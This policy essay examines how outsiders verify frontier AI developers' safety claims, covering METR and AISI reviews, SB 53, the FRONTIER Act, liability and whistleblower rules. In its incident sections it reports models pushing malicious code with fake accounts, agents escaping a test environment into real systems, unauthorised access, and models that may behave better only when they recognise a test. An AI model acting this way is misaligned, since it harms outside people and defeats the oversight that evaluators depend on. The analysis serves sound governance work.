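METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in the spring, agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion but finding its evidence inadequate. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. It had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". From that report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field since its release. A regulator deciding whether to allow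 a release could not have used that last piece of evidence, because it would not exist until after the release.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had much closer access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use.

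They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. At 1.3 times the earlier rate, a year brings about 16 months of progress, compared with three years of progress at 3 times. More access did not remove this uncertainty, because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

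Access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. The public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close to two Anthropic thought the speed-up was.

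In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A compliance check can depend on this kind of judgement, and two careful readers of the same data could disagree about whether the developer had reached the point where its framework required it to act.

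Outsiders cannot easily settle that disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material, but everyone else has to trust METR about that material.

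### How independent METR is

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, some of whom have close social ties to people at AI companies. It takes no cash from developers but accepts free use of the models it studies. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

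METR has repeatedly said in public that a developer's evidence was inadequate, which counts against the suggestion that these ties have made it timid. But the criticisms of its size and authority are hard to answer. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about as much work as one person does in half a year, while the Federal Reserve once assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the largest American banks.

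Anthropic has since offered more. In October, according to Akinai (2026) in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun, it gave six METR staff office space, company hardware and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, and it had no veto over their published risk analysis. That would fix the weakest term of the October review, but it would not give METR the power to make Anthropic change a practice.

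METR has often had far less access before a release. For the model Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It had ten business days to run a few tests of its own, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Three months earlier, METR (2026) had given Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks and found that it needed harder ones to establish an upper limit on what the model could do.

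Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside those companies. No American law required them to take part, so METR could learn only what each company was willing to share.

### What a government tester can find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. On December 1, 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk.

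In this case a public body could check OpenAI's claim about a dangerous ability without relying on the company's word. Its staff built a difficult test, ran it on models from different generations and saw a clear change.

The result has limits, though, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop the attack, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. A customer using the ordinary product against a company with a good security team might fail. The test is therefore much better evidence of what the models can do than of how well OpenAI's safeguards restrain them. A success is also more conclusive than a failure would be, because if both models had failed, AISI could not have told whether they lacked the ability or just needed more time.

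### The incident in AISI's own tests

Government testers can also lose control of a model. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI was testing several models' hacking abilities when some began acting against real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

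In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

AISI's set-up was partly to blame. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off some of their safety filters. Some tasks also contained mistakes that left them with no apparent solution, and AISI said this had pushed the models towards more transgressive behaviour, according to Cyber Daily. The testers had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they assumed alignment training made the instruction unnecessary.

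AISI handled the discovery better than it handled the test. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, according to its *Incident Report*, and AISI told the public a week later. It has since cut off internet access for this type of test. Still, a government that takes over testing from developers also takes on the danger of running the tests. It would need security staff as well as evaluators, and someone outside the institute to review its failures.

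### Models that recognise a test

AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the incident on October 23. Both found that newer Claude models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5 in similar situations. Anthropic suggested that better training might have helped, but AISI could not rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the situation as a test. The newer models' outputs described the situation as a test more often than Mythos 5's did.

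A model's ability to recognise tests could badly mislead an evaluator. Suppose two models both misbehave in 20% of situations they take to be real and 1% of those they take to be tests. The older model recognises 10% of tests, so it misbehaves in 18.1% of them. The newer one recognises 90%, so it misbehaves in only 2.9%. The newer model looks about six times safer, although both would behave identically in real use.

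More testing of the same kind would only measure the wrong rate more precisely. Testers can instead make their scenarios more realistic, or compare test results with records of how people use the model. Developers hold most of those records, so a government tester might need a developer's help to check its own test.

Telling the model that a target is real may not solve the problem either. When AISI replayed the July scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. Yet when AISI asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that the attack would be harmful. An evaluator who relied on those answers would have expected better behaviour than AISI saw.

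### CAISI's capacity and record

The American testing body, CAISI, has a much smaller budget than AISI. Its $10 million a year would pay for 20 people at $500,000 each, with nothing left for computing.

Official testing also did little to settle the dispute over Anthropic's Fable model. The government restricted the model even though, according to Anthropic, officials had helped test it and called it safe. Developers have less reason to cooperate with a testing body if its findings neither protect them from restrictions nor explain those restrictions to the public.

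A better-funded institute in another country cannot fully make up for a weak one at home. For example, the White House asked in September that models be kept from British testers, although Britain's AISI was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

### How developers have changed their commitments

Outsiders can at least compare a developer's promises from one year to the next. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* claims that over the past two years the top three developers have all retreated from their safety promises or found ways around them. ARI does not list the changes there, but each company has done something that fits the description:

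- **Anthropic** dropped its promise to slow or stop development on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. It also wrote a separate, weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models it uses internally. These two changes appear on a list by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both as necessary for flexibility.
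- **OpenAI** revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.
- **Google** released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, which describes its safety testing, only weeks later. It explained that the first release had been experimental.

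The three cases therefore support ARI's claim, although they are not equally serious. Google's case was a delay. OpenAI gave itself permission to weaken its rules, which is different from weakening them. Anthropic removed a promise that might one day have required a large sacrifice.

Amodei's defence has some merit, because a company that stopped alone might fall behind less careful rivals. Amodei argues that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards only if it stays at the frontier, and also lists costly decisions that Anthropic made for safety, such as strong safeguards against biological weapons and support for SB 53. But the argument for flexibility also gives regulators a reason not to rely on a developer's promises, because if a company will drop a commitment once competition makes it expensive, they can't count on that commitment when it matters most.

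California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. If the developer puts its more demanding promises in a separate voluntary document, the attorney general may have no way to enforce them.

### An alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026, soon after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards against misalignment at that risk level, and said OpenAI had not put them in place.

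OpenAI said it was complying with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were needed only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. The attorney general's office told Fortune it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The dispute was mostly about what OpenAI's framework meant. Outsiders could spot the possible breach because OpenAI had published both the framework and its rating of the model, so the law's transparency rules did some good. But OpenAI both wrote the rule and interpreted it. If the state doesn't challenge that interpretation in court, developers have a reason to write vague frameworks. A regulator with the power to approve frameworks could have asked OpenAI to clarify the sentence before the dispute arose.

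### Who finds out when something goes wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, in the most serious known incident of the year. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that hundreds of agents took part. METR published an investigation on August 26, so the public had an outsider's account within two months.

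California law might not have required OpenAI to tell anyone, since SB 53 requires reporting a loss of control only when someone is hurt, and exempts deception in tests designed to provoke it. Whether a hacking test fits that exemption is debatable. Reports under the law go to the state's emergency office, not to the company whose systems the model entered. OpenAI later asked Congress to close this gap.

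Developers may not notice when their models break into a system. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems three times during tests by an outside partner. It had found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January, as the company explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

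Nobody at Anthropic had noticed that incident for about seven months, and it came to light because an outsider was about to look. Outside review, like a tax audit, makes a company go through its own files, and this benefit doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. One person reading a transcript a minute would need 77 working years to get through them. Regulators will face the same volume, so they will probably have to use AI to search a developer's records too, and will want a model from a different company in case Claude is poor at recognising its own misconduct.

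Outsiders can have the facts about an incident and still not know what they mean. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. But it had told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better. A legislator who had only the letter would have concluded that the models were not at fault.

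Outsiders can learn about some problems only if the developer discloses them. In its August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also lists an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures, since doing so made it look worse than companies that said nothing. If a regulator punished every disclosure, developers would soon disclose fewer problems.

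### Claims that outsiders can and cannot verify

The table sorts some common safety claims by who could check them at the end of 2026.

| Claim | Who can check it | What limits the check |
|---|---|---|
| The developer published its framework and test results | Anyone | The documents may be vague or incomplete |
| The model has a particular dangerous ability | A skilled tester with access to the model | A failed test does not prove that the model lacks the ability |
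| The developer followed its framework on internal models | A reviewer with the developer's records | The developer can withhold evidence or end access |
| The developer's monitoring works | A reviewer who can see what the monitoring missed | The developer may not know either |
| AI is speeding up the developer's research | A reviewer with internal data | Experts disagree about what the data mean |
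| The model behaves as well in real use as in tests | Nobody, reliably | Models can recognise tests |
| A future model will not escape human control | Nobody | No agreed method of measurement exists |

Legal powers would help most with the claims in the middle of the table. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents and access to models, and the American proposals for government examiners would go further. An examiner with those powers would not have to accept redactions or worry about losing access. Testing for dangerous abilities depends more on money and skilled staff, as the difference between AISI and CAISI shows.

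Regulators can't use legal powers to obtain measurements that scientists don't yet know how to make. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring it. Developers report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or taught it to do well on the benchmark. Cotra wants developers to publish more of the underlying evidence so that many researchers can work out what a good standard would be. Anthropic instead redacted evidence in November, although its worry about helping competitors was real. A regulator could receive the sensitive details in confidence, but a few officials and METR staff would then have to develop the science largely by themselves.

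## Who answers when delegated safety work fails

Outsiders can check only some of a developer's safety claims, so a dangerous model will sometimes pass every review. Suppose a developer skips a hacking test, its verifier misses this, and criminals use the model to shut down a hospital chain. The developer, the executive who approved the release, the verifier, the regulator that licensed the verifier and the legislature that designed the scheme all had some part in the failure, and delegation makes it easier for each to blame another.

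### From the developer to the legislature

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives that would license IVOs, shows how this could happen. The developer makes the first decision on whether to release a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) questioned whether companies with a strong incentive to release risky systems should do that cost-benefit analysis themselves. After the hospital attack, the developer, the IVO and the under secretary of commerce might each have a truthful defence. The developer could cite a favourable report from its IVO. The IVO could say that it had followed the assessment plan the under secretary approved, and the under secretary could say that the law left technical judgements to the IVO.

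The bill makes the IVO's lead partner answer for its work by signing each report and certifying that it is accurate and leaves out nothing material. No executive at the developer has to sign anything comparable. An executive who wilfully broke an emergency order could go to prison for up to ten years, but the bill has no criminal penalty for skipping a test. SB 53 doesn't make a named executive responsible either. Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation would make the head of a company's inspection group personally liable. An AI law could borrow from this by having one executive sign each release decision and record any objections from safety staff.

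The regulator may be the weakest part of this arrangement. The essay *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little the bill does to set up the regulator. The bill creates the under secretary's post in a definition and lets the commerce secretary fill it without a Senate vote. Developers' fees would cover only the cost of registering them, so judging IVOs' plans would need other funding. Victims could rarely sue the regulator for judging those plans badly, because American law generally bars claims over officials' discretionary decisions.

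Congress would receive two yearly reports, one summarising safety incidents and one on whether the country had enough IVOs and whether they were independent of the industry. The reports might show that the scheme was failing, but Congress would have to pass a new law to redesign it. Congress would also be responsible for the standard. The bill accepts a model whose expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a disaster could happen even if everyone followed the law.

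### When a fine deters

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if the chance of detection, *p*, times the fine, *F*, exceeds the gain from breaking the rule, *G*:

*p* × *F* > *G*

Suppose a developer gains $20 million by skipping a test and releasing a model early. A single fine of $1 million would not deter it, because it would still be $19 million ahead even if officials were certain to catch it. If the fine is $1 million a day for 30 days, the total reaches $30 million, and the chance of detection must exceed two thirds to deter the developer. Over 100 days, a chance above 20% is enough.

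The single fine resembles SB 53, and the daily fine resembles the FRONTIER Act.

| | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer breaks its framework or fails to report an incident | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| Developer fails to register | No registration duty | $10,000 a day |
| Developer breaks an emergency order | No such orders | Up to $10 million per violation per day; possible prison for individuals |
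| Who can sue | State attorney general | US attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

Under AGORA's text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the fine depends on the violation's severity and does not accrue daily. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Even a $10 million fine would not have deterred the developer in this example.

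Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the $1 million cap with an earlier design that set fines at up to 10% of the cost of computing for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the maximum fines would be $50 million and $150 million. The chance of detection would then have to exceed 40% to deter a first violation, but only about 13% to deter a later one.

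Unlike a single fine, daily fines also give a developer that has already broken the law a reason to stop. But they work only if the violation continues. A developer that fails to publish a report breaks the law every day until it publishes, but a court might have to decide whether skipping a test before release counts as one violation or a new one each day.

A larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection, but not for a zero chance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the California law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The yearly audits in the FRONTIER Act would make detection more likely. Bad publicity and lost contracts can also deter a company, but they too depend on somebody finding out.

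### Where random checks work

A regulator can check the lower tier by sampling. If 5% of the files that makers of hiring tools submit are false, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false file (1 − 0.95⁵⁹). The sample size needed is almost the same for 5,000 files as for 500,000, so a small team can find out whether the tier has a serious problem.

Random checks are less effective at deterring any particular company. If the regulator picks 59 of 5,000 files, each company has only a 1.2% chance of an inspection. To deter a company that saves $100,000 by filing a false report, the fine would need to be about $8.5 million. The regulator can improve deterrence by responding to each false file it finds with an examination of everything else from the same company and from others that used the same auditor.

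Sampling is a poor way to choose which frontier models to examine. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, and one of the 20 is dangerous. An agency that picks five at random has a 75% chance of missing it. Even if the agency examined 19, it would have a 5% chance of missing a possible catastrophe. It therefore has to examine every release, though it can sample the developer's work within each examination. If a developer has run 1,000 tests, for example, examiners can rerun 59 of them, chosen at random.

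Gujarat's regulator got more honest reports from pollution auditors partly by repeating their readings. The FRONTIER Act would allow, but not require, similar checks on IVOs. The under secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to see whether someone else could reproduce an IVO's findings.

### What legal protection does to a developer's care

Lawsuits can compensate victims as well as deter developers. A law can leave developers open to lawsuits, require courts to presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, or give certified developers a full safe harbour. Under a presumption of reasonable care, victims can still win, but they need evidence strong enough to overcome it.

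Suppose a precaution would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%, reducing the expected damage by $10 million a year. Assume that victims would win 80% of the time if the developer had no legal protection, 30% of the time if it had a presumption in its favour, and never if it had a full safe harbour.

| Legal protection | Developer's expected saving from the precaution | Worth buying for $2 million? | Worth buying for $5 million? |
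|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8 million | Yes | Yes |
| Presumption of reasonable care | $3 million | Yes | No |
| Full safe harbour | $0 | No | No |

Both prices are well below the $10 million that society would save. If a verifier required the precaution, the developer would buy it anyway to keep its certification. Legal protection therefore matters most for precautions the verifier has not thought of, and at the frontier the developer is often the first to learn about those. A safe harbour without exceptions removes the developer's financial reason to act on that knowledge. Ball's proposal has exceptions, including one for recklessness, but it would still protect ordinary carelessness.

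The best argument for legal protection is that a voluntary scheme has to give companies a reason to join. Connecticut's pilot offers them help in court but not full immunity, so they still have some reason to do more than the verifier asks. A compulsory scheme doesn't need this incentive. SB 53 leaves victims' existing rights to sue intact, and the FRONTIER Act gives developers no protection from liability.

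OpenAI's June blueprint also rejects a blanket safe harbour. But the Institute for Security and Technology noted that the blueprint states liability for severe harm as a single principle, even though its other duties depend on liability to be effective. Congress would still have to decide what counts as reasonable care, how victims could prove that a particular model caused their loss, and whether following a federal standard would be a defence.

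Liability has limits even when the law doesn't shield a company from it. A company with $10 billion in assets cannot pay for $50 billion in damage, so the last $40 billion gives it no financial reason to be careful. Mandatory insurance could cover part of that gap.

Verifiers need some protection from liability, more than developers do. An IVO that earned $10 million a year could not survive one $1 billion judgment, and few organisations would apply for a licence on those terms. But the FRONTIER Act goes very far, allowing lawsuits against IVOs only for wilful misconduct, which it defines by reference to a law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. An IVO that acted consistently with its obligations under the Act could not be guilty of wilful misconduct, and victims could not demand its internal documents until the IVO had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.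 The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly mislead anyone in their reports, but its fines for breaking the verification rules apply only to developers. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at several times its fee, which would punish carelessness without making the work uninsurable.

### Limits on giving public power to private bodies

American constitutional law also restricts what a verifier may do. *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the federal government may not give a private body governmental power without supervising it. A private body may help only under a federal agency with authority over its work.

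Two coal cases set the basic rule. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and their workers set wages and hours for the whole industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some companies power over their competitors. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court accepted an arrangement in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

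The Court applied the rule again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses a private nonprofit to help run a fund that pays for phone and internet services. The nonprofit estimates costs and revenues, but the FCC can revise its figures and sets the amounts that companies pay. Critics said the agency rubber-stamped the nonprofit's work. The Court replied that the agency's approval was enough, even if given readily, because the nonprofit's recommendations could not take effect without it.

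In 2020 Congress let a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing under the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC could not reject a rule over policy disagreements. When people objected to the Authority's horseshoe rules, the FTC said it had no power to question them. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found this limit on the FTC's oversight unconstitutional in 2022, and Congress then let the FTC change or cancel the Authority's rules. Courts still disagree about the Authority's enforcement powers.

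Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that the change had fixed the problem with rule-making but not the one with enforcement. The Authority could still investigate, search, impose fines and seek injunctions without the FTC's approval. The FTC could reverse a penalty later, but the court thought that was too late because the penalty could already be in force and the accused might settle first.

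The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite conclusion in December 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025), the court upheld the law because the Authority is subject to FTC supervision and lacks the final say. It also reasoned that the FTC could write a rule requiring the Authority to ask permission before enforcing anything. Both sides asked the Supreme Court to step in, and the Congressional Research Service listed their petitions as pending on September 8, 2026.

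A federal verifier scheme would be safest if it satisfied the stricter court:

- An agency approves any private rule before it binds developers, and can change it for reasons of policy.
- An agency approves searches, fines and suspensions before they take effect.
- Developers do not control their competitors through a private body.

The FRONTIER Act mostly fits these conditions. An IVO examines and recommends, but the attorney general must sue for fines and the commerce secretary issues emergency orders. The risk would grow if later regulations made an IVO's recommendations automatically binding. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would be at greater risk because they could penalise their clients. So would Thomas's industry forum, which could suspend a model and would have competing developers on its board. Requiring an agency to confirm each penalty first would protect both schemes,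 but penalties would take longer.

Another objection rests on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, which requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint federal officers. Berry (2026), in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*, argues that the clause should also cover the directors of private bodies with government power. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument for the horseracing body because that body did not count as part of the government under Supreme Court precedent. A legislature that tried to control IVOs by appointing most of their directors might weaken that defence, because courts consider who appoints the board when deciding whether a body is governmental.

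Oversight could pass these legal tests and still be poor. After *Consumers' Research*, an agency with no AI experts could lawfully approve every recommendation it received, because the doctrine requires officials to have final authority but doesn't require them to understand what they approve.

### Officials and experts who change employers

The people who design and run these schemes may later work for the companies they oversee. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and colleagues lists its contributors' job changes. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of its advisers, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Two more have moved to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

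These moves show how small the field is. An official who expects to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI next year has a reason to avoid offending either company, even if nobody offers anything improper. The moves do not show, however, that anyone slanted their advice. Ball published the proposal for private governance in April 2025, while still at a think tank, and Chen's move brings expertise into a government office that needs it.

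The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to report their funding and check their own staff for conflicts of interest. It adds no waiting period for officials who leave to join a developer, so only general federal ethics rules would restrain them.

Companies can also influence an agency without hiring anyone. The Institute for Security and Technology warned that a body that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party. It recommended public notice, public comment and a reasoned explanation for each change. These steps slow the agency down, but they let outsiders see when a new standard closely matches what a developer asked for.

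### Who decides what the public may read

Under SB 53, developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction and keep the original for five years. But the law does not assign anyone to decide whether a redaction was justified. The attorney general could sue over an incomplete document, but would first have to suspect that the hidden passage should have been public.

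The Institute for Security and Technology found the same weakness in OpenAI's blueprint, which would have the developer write the report and decide what to withhold. The institute wanted developers to file a complete, confidential version with a regulator, and it wanted someone to rule on disputes.

The FRONTIER Act partly does this, since the under secretary receives each IVO's full report. If federal or state attorneys general think the public version leaves out too much, they can ask the under secretary to review it within 30 days. Researchers and journalists cannot request a review, and the procedure covers only IVOs' reports. The bill also lets developers redact their "risk-prevention mechanisms", which SB 53 does not list as a reason for redaction. Since these reports are largely about how developers prevent risk, a broad reading of that term could leave the public with very little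 information.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a developer skipped a test or hid a bad result. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also give monthly updates to anyone who reports through their anonymous internal channel.

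The law protects staff whose jobs include managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a danger, even if it breaks no law. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law to report violations, but have weaker protection for reporting dangers that are legal. This gap matters because developers write their own frameworks, so a serious danger that a framework ignores may not involve any violation. Lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections, according to the California Legislature analysis, although developers often hire outsiders to test their models.

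Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising that employees need a secure way to raise concerns. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, think the law's protections are inadequate as written, but that the state could improve them by how it interprets the law. For instance, the attorney general could publish examples of a "specific and substantial" danger, so that employees would not have to guess what qualifies before risking their careers.

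The FRONTIER Act has no whistleblower section. It would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but would not stop a developer from firing an employee who did. The earlier bipartisan draft included such protections, IAPP's *A view from DC* reported. Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, has introduced the House version of a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI, so the omission may not reflect opposition. But if Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, federal officials would depend on reports from insiders whom the Act does not protect from being fired.

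### Taking authority back without stopping oversight

Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, praises the government's power to revoke an IVO's licence when its work fails in practice. Regulators may hesitate to use that power if nobody can replace the IVO. Suppose three IVOs assess five developers, and the largest IVO assesses three of them. If it lost its licence, the other two IVOs would have to take on three developers they had never examined. The bill does not specify who would assess those developers in the meantime.

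California's SB 53 includes a simple fallback. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. If the federal rule later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw its acceptance, and the state duty applies again. A developer that chooses the federal rule and then breaks it also violates California law. A verifier scheme could work the same way. If an IVO lost its licence, its clients would report directly to the agency until they had a new IVO.

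The agency could also restrict an IVO's licence without revoking it. It might bar the IVO from assessing cyber risk but let it continue with biological risk, or require official approval of each report for six months. The FAA took back one of Boeing's certification powers and later returned it in stages. Steps like these make it easier for the agency to act before the evidence is strong enough to justify closing an IVO.

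Models that the IVO has already approved need a separate rule. Withdrawing them all at once could harm hospitals and businesses that use them, but taking no action could keep a dangerous model in use. The agency could pause new releases, keep existing models available under extra monitoring, and reassess the most capable ones first. Any legal protection from certification could last for a short fixed period while developers found another verifier, whereas Ball's proposal would end it immediately.

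If a developer's own judgement is the problem, the government may have to suspend the developer's authority to release or use a model. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can cover a single use or group of users, and they extend to versions the developer makes by modifying the model. Each order must include the conditions that would end it. The IVO would keep working during the suspension so officials could learn whether the developer had fixed the problem.

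All of this requires people ready to take over. If an IVO assesses three developers and each assessment takes five people, the agency needs 15 qualified examiners or a binding promise from another IVO to supply them. At $500,000 each, the examiners would cost $7.5 million a year. In normal years, they could do some of the examinations, as under ARI's plan.
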